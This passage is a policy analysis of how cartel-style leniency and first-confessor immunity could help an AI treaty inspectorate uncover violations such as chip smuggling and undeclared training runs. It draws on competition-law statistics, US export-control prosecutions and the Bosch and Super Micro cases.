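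Later figures also give little sign that cases were quick. The Commission's investigations lasted 3.8 years on average in Zhou's sample from 1996 to 2014, and 5.5 years in 2017–2019 according to *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019*. Borrell and colleagues found weak evidence that leniency itself lengthened investigations, contrary to Brenner. These findings make it believable that leniency could increase the number of cartels, but nobody has identified a country where it did.

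The effect may also differ between cartels. In Harrington and Chang's simulations, leniency generally reduced the number of industries that could form a cartel and shortened the life of fragile cartels. In some cases it lengthened the life of the most stable ones, whose members had little reason to betray one another and now faced a busier authority. Similar effects would do an AI inspectorate more harm than good if the most disciplined groups were also hiding the largest training runs.

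An authority can avoid the problem by handling confessions quickly. Harrington and Chang show that leniency reduces the number of cartels if leniency cases take little enough work. Leniency also reduces the number if the authority was discovering very few cartels before, because there is little other enforcement to displace. A new inspectorate would have little to displace at first, but confessions would compete for its inspectors' time as soon as it had other cases.

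### The fall in applications since 2015

If leniency has reduced the number of cartels, firms should eventually have fewer to confess. Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The COVID-19 pandemic explains only part of the fall, because applications in 2019 were already 42% below their 2015 level.

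Leniency applications then recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). That total covers 47 jurisdictions and excludes the United States, according to the OECD's *The main trends in competition enforcement*. Applications fell again in 2024, by 20%, in the last year of the OECD's ten-year review. The annual changes in the review imply that applications in 2024 were more than a third below their 2015 level.

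The optimistic explanation is that heavy fines and earlier confessions have deterred cartels. Some of the largest fines ever imposed, including those on the truck makers, came between 2016 and 2018. But Lapenta cites European and American studies suggesting that the share of cartels escaping detection has stayed high and fairly stable. Deterrence also fits poorly with the 58% rise in applications in 2023, since the number of cartels is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

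Another possible explanation for the decline is that authorities came to rely on leniency and neglected other ways of finding cartels, so firms saw less risk in staying silent. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2024) calls this a major contributor. We would also expect this effect from Harrington and Chang's model.

Figures from the pandemic partly support this explanation. In 2020, when authorities could not easily visit offices, unannounced raids fell by 64% and leniency applications by 46%. The later figures fit less well. Raids more than doubled in 2021 while applications rose by only 12%, and in 2023 applications rose steeply while raids fell by 13%. Firms may react slowly, or raids may be a poor measure of the risk firms perceive.

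Confessing may also have become more expensive, because of damages suits, long proceedings and the need to apply in several countries. Damages suits cannot fully explain the decline in applications, since applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on such suits had not recently changed. Programs may also attract fewer applications as they age. In the OECD data, applications are most numerous when a program is between 12 and 24 years old, although few programs are older than that. Lapenta concludes that no single cause is large enough to explain the decline.

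The totals also count every applicant from a cartel, not only the first, so they do not show how many cartels the confessions exposed. An AI inspectorate would learn more by recording whether each confession revealed an ongoing violation that it did not know about. If it received no confessions, it could not tell whether everyone was complying or whether violators felt safe. Inspecting some sites at random would give it a separate estimate of how common violations were, at least among the sites it knew about.

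## Finding the violations that need several independent parties

Every member of a cement cartel is a separate company that knows about the cartel and faces its own fine. Violations of an AI treaty will vary much more in how many independent parties they involve. A smuggled shipment of chips may pass through half a dozen companies in several countries, while a laboratory that trains a forbidden model on its own has no partner that could confess first. The designer of a leniency program needs to know which violations resemble a cartel before deciding whom to offer immunity.

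### Four questions about each violation

1. Who must take part? List everyone whose work the violation needs, then keep only those who would know that they were helping to break the rules.
2. Do they answer to different owners and governments? It helps to ask who could order them to keep quiet. If one parent company or one ministry could silence two of them, they count as one party.
3. Could each of them prove the violation? Each needs something that inspectors can check and that implicates the others, such as an address, serial numbers or payment records.
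4. Would each face a penalty of its own? The penalty has to hurt that party in particular, and the authority has to be able to cancel it for one party without cancelling it for the rest.

If at least two parties pass all four tests, the violation is a candidate for first-confessor immunity. If everyone who passes works for the same firm, the offer of immunity has to reach individuals inside it. If nobody passes, the inspectorate has to find the violation by other means.

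Whether immunity can persuade participants to report a violation depends first on whether they know about it. An electrician who wires a secret data center thinking it is an ordinary one has nothing to confess and probably no penalty to escape, so immunity gives them no reason to come forward. But they also have little reason to lie to an inspector about what they saw, so unwitting participants can make outside detection more likely. Many other people suspect something and prefer not to ask. Immunity will attract them only if the law also punishes people who deliberately avoid finding out.

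Counting every company involved, rather than only the independent parties that know about the violation, can greatly overstate the chance that someone will confess. Suppose ten companies help to hide a data center and each has an independent 8% chance of confessing. Each company then faces a 53% chance that at least one of the other nine will confess, which is above the 29% threshold at which confessing became the better choice in the earlier example of the developer and the operator. But if only three of the ten know about the violation, and two of those three belong to the same corporate group, there are only two independent parties. Each faces an 8% chance that the other will confess, which is below the threshold, so both stay silent.

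### Seven violations compared

The ratings below assume that no government ordered or protected the violation, and that national law punishes everyone who knowingly took part.

| Violation | Knowing participants it needs | Different owners or governments? | Could each prove it? | Separate penalties? | Fit with first-confessor immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting AI chips from registration | Buyer of record, broker, final user; sometimes the seller or shipper | Usually, and often in several countries | Yes, with orders, payments and serial numbers | Yes | Strong |
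| Building an undeclared data center | Operator, developer, probably the chip supplier | Often | Operator and developer could; a supplier could prove its own deliveries | Yes | Strong if the firms are separate |
| Splitting a forbidden training run across rented computing | Developer; the owners of the computers may not know | Yes, but this matters little if the owners are unwitting | An owner could prove only its own part | Only for owners that knew | Weak |
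| Falsifying declarations with an auditor's help | Declaring firm, auditor | Yes, if the auditor is truly independent | Yes | Yes | Strong, but with only two parties |
| Moving model weights abroad | Sender, recipient | Depends on whether the recipient is a subsidiary | Usually | The recipient may be out of reach | Mixed |
| Forbidden run on a lab's own hardware | Managers and engineers of one lab | No | Many of the staff could | Only for individuals | Individuals only |
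| Banned research by a small team | A few researchers | Usually not | Yes | Only for individuals | Individuals only, and weak |

Somebody has to buy diverted chips, move them and use them without their appearing in the treaty's register. The rules partly determine who counts as a knowing participant. The MIRI draft would require notice 14 days before any transfer of AI chips, so a seller that skipped the notice could hardly claim ignorance. Without such a rule, the seller could believe it had made an ordinary sale.

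An undeclared data center needs chips too, along with an operator and a developer. Builders and power companies would see a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but they would not necessarily know that the operator had failed to declare it. If the inspectorate let suppliers check whether a site was on the register before they signed a contract, any that found it missing and signed anyway would be knowing participants.

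Splitting a training run looks like a violation with many parties, but most of them may be unwitting. Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit, using only clusters of 16 H100s, which the draft would let their owners keep outside declared facilities. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one cluster does about 5 × 10²² operations in 90 days. The developer would need about 20 clusters, and could rent each from a different company. Every one of those companies would see a customer renting 16 chips, which is a perfectly normal thing to do. None could tell from its own records that the total went over the limit. (The developer would also have to make training work across scattered machines, and the draft would restrict research on doing so.)

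A false declaration backed by a corrupt auditor is closer to a cartel of two. Each side has both the true and the false figures, and the auditor can lose its business as well as pay a fine. However, an auditor fooled by the firm has nothing to confess. It also matters who employs the auditor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests full-time auditors supplied by the authorities, and cites the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. Such an auditor would be more independent than one who relied on the firm for next year's fee.

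Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can be sent abroad without a ship or warehouse. If a laboratory sends them to an unrelated foreign firm, each side could expose the other, although the foreign firm may be safe from punishment in its own country. If the laboratory sends them to its own overseas subsidiary, only one party is involved. An employee acting alone could also copy them for a foreign buyer, in which case the employer is a victim and has nothing to confess.

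A forbidden run on a lab's own hardware would probably involve many engineers, but they would all have the same employer. Scher proposes that high-risk organizations periodically submit statements from several employees, for example five or more from different divisions, that no banned research is under way or planned. If the law punished false statements, each signatory would have a personal penalty to escape. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary, and a lab could choose signatories who knew nothing.

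Banned research by a small team is even harder to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would require anyone to declare. Scher considers clusters of this size practically undetectable, so a loyal team would have little to fear. The team becomes more exposed if it wants to test its ideas at a larger scale, because it then has to approach somebody with more chips.

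### Supply chains and single firms

Immunity for the first party to confess works best against supply-chain violations because goods and money have to pass between firms. Each transfer leaves records with both sides, and no single manager can order everyone to keep quiet. The firms may also be in different countries, so a threat that silences one may not reach another.

Supply chains also involve firms that gain little from the secret. The developer in the earlier example, which gained 30, would confess only if its distrust of its partner exceeded 29%. A freight forwarder that gained only 12, with everything else the same, would confess if its distrust exceeded 4%. This result depends on the forwarder facing the full penalty of 100. If the law reduced its penalty to 40, in proportion to its smaller gain, the threshold would return to 29%. A designer who wants minor participants to confess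 should therefore be wary of giving them much lighter penalties than the organizers.

When all the work takes place inside one firm, offering leniency to firms gives it little reason to report. No other firm can claim leniency first, so it can wait and see whether an investigation starts. Only its own staff might report before it does. An engineer may have the evidence and, facing prison, a reason to seek leniency, but the employer controls the engineer's pay and career and probably knows who had access to the relevant files.

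### The roles in two chip-smuggling cases

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have to hide their shipments from a government that is looking for them. Their methods are probably the best available evidence of how firms would work together to conceal violations of an AI treaty.

Operation Gatekeeper was an investigation into a network with branches in Texas, New York and Virginia. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Their case involved at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company.

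A larger case involves Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China.

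Apart from what Hsu and Sun have admitted in their guilty pleas, the roles in this table are allegations:

| Role | Operation Gatekeeper | Super Micro case |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | A large US technology company and a Massachusetts retailer | Super Micro |
| Buyer of record | Hao Global and other intermediaries | The Southeast Asian company |
| Organizers | Staff of a Hong Kong logistics firm and its Shenzhen affiliate | Liaw, Chang, Sun and other brokers |
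| Shell companies | Two in Colorado | None described |
| Storage and freight | A warehouse firm and a New York shipping company | A logistics firm that repacked servers in unmarked boxes |
| Disguise | Gong's workers, who covered Nvidia labels with those of a fake brand | Sun and another broker, who set up thousands of dummy servers with others' help |
| Data center | Yuan's firm, which sold data-center services and considered posing as the customer | False leases for data-center space |
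| Final users | Customers in China | Customers in China |

In a newer case with a similar structure, prosecutors allege that EarthMade Computer, a California reseller, routed restricted servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). They say it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, so firms that look like carriers may also be paying for the goods.

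### How the smuggling cases came to light

The first known breakthrough in Operation Gatekeeper came from a stopped shipment. Commerce Department agents held 32 chips in Atlanta on February 24, 2025, according to Covering Katy's local news report *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that a shipment seized there that month had incorrect and misclassified paperwork. Neither account explains why agents looked at the shipment, so they may have received a tip earlier.

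The warehouse firm came closest to reporting first. Christopher O'Neill, a Commerce Department agent, set out the case against Gong in a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025). He writes that on May 10, 2025, a representative of the firm told agents about 14 pallets in its New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way, and gave them photographs of the goods. He does not say whether the representative or the agents made contact first, and he does not accuse the firm of knowing about the smuggling. The firm's delivery orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, though the representative had seen boxes marked "Nvidia".

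Other participants talked only after agents had found them. One of Gong's workers gave a statement after his arrest on an immigration charge. After agents approached an employee of Yuan's firm, the employee began providing information and received neither money nor a lighter sentence for it, according to a second agent's sworn statement (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). When 85 more chips arrived at the office, the employee told agents, sent photographs, and later handed over the Nvidia labels that a conspirator had ordered removed. Agents followed the shipment to New Jersey and stopped it before it left for Taiwan.

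The Justice Department did not say what started the Super Micro investigation when it announced the charges. The company said that prosecutors informed it of the indictment, according to The Standard's *US charges 3 people tied to Super Micro Computer*, which suggests that it did not start the case by confessing. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, about seven months after he was charged. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that he did so in a deal with prosecutors, that Liaw denies the charges and that Chang has not appeared in court. Sun would have been an ideal first confessor because he was an outside broker who dealt with the organizers and, according to prosecutors, had prepared the dummy servers himself.

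There is no public sign that a knowing participant in either case confessed before the authorities began investigating. This is weak evidence about immunity, since prosecutors may keep an early informant secret and export law has its own rules on self-disclosure. The Chinese participants also had less to fear than they would under a treaty their own government had signed, because the export rules they allegedly broke were American. But the cases show that a long chain of participants does not by itself produce confessions.

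### What reduces the number of independent parties

Fox and O'Neill mention more than a dozen companies in the Gatekeeper network, but far fewer independent parties that knew about the scheme. The Hong Kong logistics firm belonged to the Shenzhen company's corporate network, and Yuan's firm was a subsidiary of the Beijing company. One conspirator had registered a German company that appeared as the customer on a packing slip. One of the Colorado companies had an address in a shared office where nobody had heard of it, and the conspirators wrote that the other "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny". Excluding these companies leaves about four such parties in the charges: Hsu, Gong, the Shenzhen group and the Beijing group. A Singapore company that signed certificates about the chips' end use might be a fifth, but Fox does not establish what it knew.

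A shell company also has little to lose. A court could fine Hao Global up to twice what the offense brought in, but the US attorney said the company had virtually no assets, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, which was the threat that mattered. An immunity offer should therefore treat a shell and its owner as one party.

Common ownership can be hard to see from companies' addresses. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Such a chain could cross several borders without adding an independent party. An inspectorate would need to know who ultimately owns each firm before it could judge how likely the firms were to report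 each other.

Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, visibly reduces the number of independent parties. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models. If such a company broke a treaty, it would still need outside factories to make the chips, but those factories would have no reason to know how it used the chips. State ownership can have the same effect across companies that look separate. A state-owned chip supplier and a state-owned data-center operator may have different managers, but if the same ministry appoints both, neither has much freedom to report the other.

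Organizers can also limit what their helpers learn. Gong's worker got warehouse addresses through a group chat, went to them in Gong's vehicle and covered up labels for cash. He told agents that Gong never explained why, though he suspected that "it was not a good thing" and had seen videos about the export restrictions. He did not know where the boxes went next. In Yuan's case, a conspirator asked him to make sure that the people inspecting the chips did not mention China or who had sent them. Someone who knows this little could tell inspectors about one warehouse, but their testimony alone could not convict the organizers.

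The same can happen inside a large firm. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to remove the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Super Micro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. If that and the allegations are true, the company could not have confessed even with a guarantee of immunity, because those who could have authorized a confession either knew nothing or were taking part. The procedure should count the people who know and can decide to report, rather than treat every firm as one informed party.

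Inspectors can sometimes reverse this by telling unwitting participants what they are handling, but doing so may alert others in the network, who may then destroy evidence that a participant could have handed over. In June 2025, agents visited the New Jersey warehouse holding the 85 chips from Yuan's office, and its employees answered their questions. Soon afterwards, the shipping documents and the freight forwarder changed, apparently because somebody in the network had heard about the visit. After an earlier seizure, one member of a group chat had told the others to "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

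AI may replace researchers, the largest group of potential informants. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any researchers. The firms that supply and house the chips would be among the few outsiders who could expose it.

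## Making silence risky through penalties and outside detection

Chip suppliers and data-center operators will expose a secret project only if staying silent seems riskier to them than confessing. Immunity is worth the penalty it removes multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Immunity is therefore worth about $10 million when the fine is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 1%, or when the fine is $20 million and the chance is 50%.

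Heavier fines can't always make up for poor detection. A broker with $5 million in assets cannot pay more than $5 million, so raising the fine above that amount doesn't make immunity more valuable. Beyond that point, only better detection or a non-monetary penalty gives the broker more reason to talk.

### Penalties that would hurt an AI company

The closest American model for punishing treaty violations is export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (BIS, 2024) lists the civil penalties, which need no criminal conviction. BIS can fine a violator twice the value of the transaction or about $365,000, whichever is greater. It can also revoke export licenses and ban the violator from exporting. The Justice Department can prosecute willful violations as crimes.

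| Penalty | Whom it would hurt most | Who could impose it under current US law |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Profitable suppliers and operators | BIS or a court, for export violations |
| Prison | Executives and engineers | A court, for willful export violations |
| Loss of chip supply | Developers | BIS, but only for chips going abroad |
| Exclusion from markets | Chip makers and others that sell abroad | BIS, by banning exports |
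| Loss of an operating license | Developers and data-center operators | Nobody, because there is no general federal license to train AI |

Fines under this law can be large. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for exports to a company on the US government's restricted list, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. That was the statutory maximum of twice the value of the exports, which implies they were worth about $126 million. This formula works for smuggled shipments because they have a price. But a developer that trains a forbidden model on its own chips sells nothing, so a treaty would have to base the fine on something else, such as the developer's worldwide revenue.

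Prison is harder for a rich company to absorb than a fine. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division, points out in *Old Crime, New Code* that shareholders pay a corporate fine but do not serve a prison sentence. The three Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years. Scher considers prison a plausible penalty for banned AI research, and guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. The threat of prison is weaker if prosecutors must prove that a treaty crime was willful, as under export law, because managers who took care not to learn the details may then have little to fear.

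Losing access to new chips is probably the worst penalty for a developer as a company, because it could not expand or replace old hardware. BIS's power over exports would not stop an American developer from buying chips at home. The MIRI draft would fill this gap by requiring approval for every transfer of AI chips. But the threat would not deter a developer that governments had already cut off, or one that expected a single hidden run to produce everything it needed.

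The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued 29 orders denying export privileges to convicted parties in the 2025 fiscal year. A chip maker with customers around the world would have far more to lose from such an order than a developer that sells mainly at home.

Congress is considering bills that would come closer to an operating license. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The power to block a release would worry a company that needs to sell its model, but not one that wants to use the model in secret.

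A sensible scheme would threaten developers with prison for the responsible executives and loss of chip supply, and suppliers with exclusion from markets. The authority must also be able to waive each penalty for those who confess. A prosecutor can waive a prison sentence without anyone else's agreement, but if suppliers in four countries would cut off a developer, immunity requires all four governments to agree.

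### Detection that could start a race

A detection method can catch violators without prompting any of them to confess. To start a race to confess, it has to make several independent parties worry at about the same time that they will be caught, and each has to know that the others are worried.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them technical. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do, network taps could intercept the data passing between them, and sensors could measure things like power use. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, whereas the human layers need relatively little preparation.

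Inspectors could start monitoring data centers without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras. They could then compare the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared, and rerun some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust.

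This accounting has to be precise. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier example of rented clusters, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the total. An operator would have to account for about 97% of its chips' time before inspectors could rule out a violation.

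Monitoring declared sites would still be useful if it drove violators to hidden ones, because a hidden site needs a secret supply of chips and usually more partners. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, since only a few companies make advanced chips.

Chip tracking also looks like the best way to start a race to confess. If inspectors find that 2,000 chips have gone missing between a seller and the registered buyer, they can question the seller, broker, shipper and buyer on the same day. Each knows that the others face the same questions and that any of them might have the delivery address. A strange power meter reading, by contrast, might alarm only the operator.

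Interviews work mainly by making people distrust one another. An engineer interviewed alone can't know what a colleague told the inspector. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but an engineer is unlikely to confess in front of an official whose government might be involved in the violation. Scher also lists sting operations, in which an investigator might pose as a customer looking for illegal computing power, so that chip owners would have to suspect every such customer.

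Intelligence services may find projects that inspectors would miss, but violators who do not know they are being watched have no reason to confess. To get confessions, a service has to reveal something, and it may lose a source by doing so. It could pass a location to the inspectorate, which could then visit without explaining why. Short-notice inspections frighten violators less if nobody uses them. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such an inspection at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

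### Self-disclosure of export violations

Export law is the nearest existing test of whether AI suppliers would report themselves. BIS invites companies to report their own violations, a process called voluntary self-disclosure. The company sends a short notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account, with documents and the identity of everyone involved. For serious violations, BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* recommends that the company review its previous five years of exports. BIS answers reports of minor violations within 60 days with either a warning letter or a letter saying it will take no action.

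Since September 2024, if a company discloses a violation that BIS does not consider egregious, the starting penalty is at most half the value of the transaction, compared with up to the full value if the company does not disclose. BIS can then raise or lower the penalty, and it treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to raise it.

The 2024 reform made disclosure worth much more in large cases. Under the old rules, the starting penalty for a $100 million transaction could not exceed $125,000 with disclosure or $250,000 without it, so disclosing saved the company at most $125,000. The limits are now $50 million and $100 million, so the same 50% discount can save it up to $50 million.

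The company still cannot be sure what it will get in return for disclosing, because BIS decides how much weight to give a disclosure and can refer the case to prosecutors anyway. The American leniency policy of 1978 had the same defect.

Prosecutors have since made their own offer more predictable. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced a Corporate Enforcement Policy for all corporate crimes except antitrust offenses. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) sets out its terms. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that reports in good faith but narrowly fails to meet the conditions can usually get an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the normal range. Telling only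 a regulator such as BIS generally does not count, so an exporter has to tell prosecutors too.

The policy was a large change for the National Security Division, the part of the Justice Department that prosecutes export crimes. The Division had long offered less leniency because it regarded these crimes as uniquely serious, according to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026). On March 30 it confirmed that it would follow the new policy (Abrams, 2026, *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*). A company that reports itself can now expect no prosecution, rather than an agreement with conditions.

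### The Bosch case

The German engineering company Bosch was the first to benefit, according to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries sold sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US licenses. The goods came from outside the United States, but US law covered them because of their links to American technology.

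In a letter of June 15, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) blamed the sales on compliance staff who were not equipped to interpret the rule. Bosch had also missed several warnings from other companies. It reported the sales to BIS and prosecutors before finishing its own investigation, and added 66 people to its compliance staff. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but promised nothing to its employees.

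Bosch still paid about $36 million, more than three times what it had earned from the sales. BIS (2026) set a penalty of $36,184,680, half of the $72,369,361 in sales. Bosch also agreed to give up its pre-tax profit of about $11.4 million. Prosecutors counted about $7.8 million of its payment to BIS toward that sum, which left about $3.6 million to pay. BIS suspended about the same amount of its own penalty, so the total stayed at about $36 million.

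These figures show how likely outside detection must be for an offer to halve the penalty to work. Suppose a company in Bosch's position looked only at the civil penalty. Disclosure would cost it $36 million for certain. If it risked a $72 million penalty for staying silent and being caught, disclosure would pay only if the chance of detection was above 50%. If BIS instead imposed the statutory maximum of about $145 million, that threshold would fall to 25%. If disclosure cost the company only its profit, the threshold against the $72 million penalty would be 16%. The threat of prosecution or an export ban would lower all these thresholds, which is one reason real companies disclose even when detection is less likely.

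Bosch is also a poor proxy for a conspirator. It told prosecutors its mistakes were not willful, and nothing in the letter suggests it had a secret agreement with a partner who might have reported first. In another case, TE Connectivity paid $5.8 million after disclosing unauthorized exports of low-level items to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programs, according to BIS.

### How many companies disclose

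The most recent total is from 2009, when an official said that BIS received about 200 disclosures a year, according to FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS*. BIS's latest annual report has figures for warning letters, seizures and arrests, but not for disclosures.

Disclosures of serious violations have risen since BIS began changing its policy in 2022, but it is unclear by how much. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) cites an official figure of an 80% increase for 2023. BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports an increase of nearly 30% for the year after the changes. The two figures may cover different periods, and without a starting number, neither shows how many companies came forward.

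Most disclosures concern small mistakes or nothing illegal. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* page from the 2000s, 55% of the disclosures resolved in fiscal year 2005 revealed no violation and 42% ended in a warning letter. A former BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily in 2024 that the vast majority still ended in warning letters. So the program is good evidence that careful companies will report their own errors, but little evidence about whether smugglers would report each other.

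### Why self-disclosure does not start a race

Under cartel leniency, only one firm can win immunity, while BIS and the National Security Division can reward every company that qualifies. Suppose a broker and a buyer took part in the same illegal shipment. The broker reports it on Monday and the buyer on Tuesday, before any agency has opened an inquiry. Both can get credit from BIS, but under leniency only the broker could get immunity.

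Self-disclosure puts some pressure on companies to hurry, because a company loses its BIS credit if a federal agency has already learned much the same facts from someone else and begun an inquiry. The broker's report could therefore hurt the buyer if BIS acted on it at once. But the buyer only has to report before investigators reach that point, and it gains nothing by reporting before the broker does. Two partners who trust each other can agree to stay silent and then report together if trouble comes.

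The Justice Department kept the race to confess first for cartels when it wrote its 2026 policy. Glad, who took part in the discussions, believes the antitrust exception reflects how much department leaders value clear incentives for reporting. A company that has committed both price fixing and fraud can now seek leniency for the price fixing and use the new policy for the fraud. An AI treaty could make the same division, offering ordinary self-disclosure to a company that made a mistake by itself and immunity to the first party to confess a violation that several agreed to hide.

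### Threats that violators would not believe

Even the largest fines in export law are small compared with what a lead in AI might be worth. Suppose a developer illegally buys $500 million of chips for a hidden training run and values the resulting lead at $10 billion. The maximum civil fine on the purchase would be $1 billion. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would come out $9 billion ahead as long as it could keep the lead. If the chance of detection were 10% and the developer fully trusted its partners, it would have no reason to confess until the penalty reached $100 billion.

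No realistic fine will offset what a developer could gain from a secret training run, so a treaty has to reduce that gain as well. Inspectors could stop the run, delete the model and bar the developer from selling anything built with it. But researchers would keep what they learned, and copies of the model may survive. Detecting a run before it finishes is therefore more useful than imposing a larger fine afterwards.

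Governments may also refuse to punish a company they depend on. A country that cut off its leading developer's chips would weaken its own position in AI, and the developer knows this. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its government will spare it, a $1 billion penalty deters it no more than a certain penalty of $200 million. BIS imposed the maximum fine on Applied Materials, a major American company, but the fine left it in business. Imprisoning the executives responsible is easier for a government to accept than closing the company, because the other staff can keep working and using the chips. Other treaty members could close their own markets to the company without asking its home government.

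If an inspectorate just waits for confessions, violators may stop believing its threats. In 2024 the US Senate found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was underfunded and relied on companies to comply voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in illicit sales*. BIS has since become more aggressive. Civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in fiscal year 2025 it made 1,840 checks on buyers and on shipped goods in 73 countries.

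A treaty could prevent this drift by setting a minimum number of unannounced visits each year and giving them a budget that managers cannot spend on handling confessions. If inspectors visited 100 of 1,000 registered sites at random each year, and recognized every violation they saw, they would have a 27% chance of discovering a violation that lasted three years. These random visits would never include an unregistered site, so the inspectorate would also need investigators who work only on tracing missing chips.

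## Choosing between immunity for firms and for individuals

When investigators trace missing chips to a company, either the company or somebody who works there could confess. A company can hand over years of records and produce its staff as witnesses, but its leaders decide whether it confesses, and they may have the most to hide. An engineer can go to the inspectorate without the board's consent, but may know about only part of the violation, and the employer can fire or sue them for talking.

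A treaty should offer immunity to both firms and individuals. Problems can arise when a firm and an individual report the same violation, because the first report can make the second much less valuable. The Antitrust Division has offered immunity to both since 1994 and began offering rewards to individuals in 2025, so its program is probably the best guide to how these offers interact.

### The American rules

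On August 10, 1994, exactly a year after announcing its revised corporate policy, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division issued a separate *Leniency Policy for Individuals*. The Division promises not to charge a person who reports a cartel before an investigation begins and meets three conditions. The Division must not have heard about the cartel from anyone else. The person must report candidly and completely, and keep cooperating. The person also must not have coerced anyone into the cartel or clearly been the one who led or started it. Prosecutors decide case by case whether to give immunity to people who miss a condition.

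Staff can also get protection through their employer if the firm qualifies for leniency before an investigation begins. Under the Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement* manual, this guarantee covers only current directors, officers and employees. A firm that applies later may still get immunity for itself, but the Antitrust Division does not promise to protect its staff.

An employee's report can therefore damage the employer's position. If an engineer reports on Monday and the firm on Tuesday, the firm loses its automatic immunity because the Division has already heard about the cartel. The firm may still get immunity as a later applicant, but only if the Division thinks that would be fair to others. Immunity for its managers is now at the prosecutors' discretion.

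If the firm reports first, engineers who still work there get protection by cooperating, but one who left last year may get none, because the firm's guarantee covers only current staff and the offer to individuals closed when the firm reported. AI companies recruit heavily from one another, so a treaty should extend the firm's protection to former staff.

*Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a chapter in a handbook on leniency, explains that the program "intentionally creates potential friction" between a company and its culpable staff. A manager who fears that a colleague will confess has a reason to press the company to confess first.

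### Why rewards make a secret more expensive

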